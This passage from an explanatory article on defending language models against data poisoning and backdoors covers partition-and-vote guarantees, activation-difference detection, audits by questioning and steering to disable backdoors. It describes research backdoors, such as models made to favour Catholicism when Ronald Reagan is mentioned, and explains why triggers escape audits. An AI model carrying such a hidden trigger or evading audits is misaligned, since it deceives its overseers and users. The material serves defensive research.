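number of inserted examples < lead ÷ 2

If 160 of 250 models vote "cat" and 70 vote "dog", the lead is 90, and an attacker cannot change the answer by inserting 44 or fewer examples. This guarantee holds whatever the poisoned examples contain. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that it also covers backdoors if the trigger does not fool models trained without poison.

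Levine and Feizi could guarantee the answers for at least half of the test pictures against more than 500 inserted pictures on MNIST, but against only nine on CIFAR-10. A network can learn to recognise most handwritten digits from a small part of MNIST, but it needs many more pictures to recognise the animals and vehicles in CIFAR-10, so that dataset cannot be split into as many useful parts.

Rare subjects have the same problem in an extreme form. In the earlier example, the famous museum has 20,000 true documents and the village museum has 20. Suppose a model gives the right opening year for a museum if it was trained on at least one true document about it, and otherwise picks uniformly at random from ten years, one of which is right.

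| Museum | Parts | Models that have seen a true document | Votes for the right year | Votes for each wrong year | Inserted documents that cannot change the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 499 |
| Village | 1,000 | about 20 | about 118 | about 98 | about 9 |
| Famous | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 9 |
| Village | 20 | about 13 | about 14 | about 1 | about 6 |

With 1,000 parts, the answer about the famous museum is safe from 250 poisoned documents, the number that planted Souly and colleagues' backdoor, but the correct answer about the village museum has only a thin lead. That lead depends on the other 980 models spreading their votes evenly across wrong answers. If most of them give the same wrong answer, such as a year in which many local museums opened, they outvote the 20 models whose training data include the correct one, even without an attack. With 20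 parts, the correct answer about the village museum has a clear majority, but the guarantee covers fewer than ten inserted documents for either museum.

A better way of combining models may not remove this trade-off. Wang and colleagues show that partitioning comes within a constant factor of the best possible defence if their lethal dose conjecture is right and each model learns as efficiently as possible from its data. In that case, the village museum is vulnerable mainly because there is so little true text about it.

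The guarantee assumes that well-supported features are enough for good accuracy, which Khaddaj and colleagues consider unrealistic because many useful features appear in only a few examples. The defence is also difficult to apply to language models. Answering one question would require running all 1,000 models, each trained on a thousandth of the text, and there is no simple way to take a vote on free-form answers as there is for labels.

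### Detecting and removing backdoors after training

Defences that examine the finished model do not change its training data, so they do not directly reduce what the model learns about rare subjects. Most also need information beyond the finished model, such as an earlier version of it or the trigger.

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compares a model's internal activity before and after fine-tuning on a narrow subject. The researchers measured the average difference on the first few tokens of random text, then added it to the model's activity while it generated text. The output resembled the fine-tuning data, which revealed what the model had trained on. The method requires a copy of the model from before fine-tuning, so it cannot reveal poison already in that copy. A few poisoned examples among many unrelated ones may also leave a much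 fainter trace than a whole dataset on one subject.

An auditor who has no earlier copy of the model can still question it. Draganov and colleagues asked their models directly about their preferences and used another model to flag signs that something was wrong. It flagged a concern in every test of models trained on the ordinary version of the poison, but also in 30% of tests of clean models. Automated audits with Petri, a tool that uses one model to question another over several turns, barely distinguished poisoned models from clean ones.

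Backdoors were harder to find. Direct questioning worked much less well on models that the researchers had poisoned to favour Catholicism when a prompt mentioned Ronald Reagan. An auditor who does not know that Reagan is the trigger has little reason to mention him in a question about religion. Draganov and colleagues recommend combining provenance, checks on whole datasets and audits of the trained model.

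Switching off a known backdoor can also require knowing its trigger. In *Ghost Hunt*, a November 2026 post, Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to disable backdoors in 16 models with up to 8 billion parameters by pushing their internal activity in a chosen direction. They first used a direction based on six general questions that Anthropic had used to detect models with hidden backdoors, but it worked no better than random directions. A direction based on the trigger worked better, but someone who downloads a suspicious model would not normally know the trigger.

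The intervention can also damage the model in ways that standard tests don't detect. Harabor and colleagues found that multiple-choice benchmarks could miss a decline in the quality of the model's written answers.
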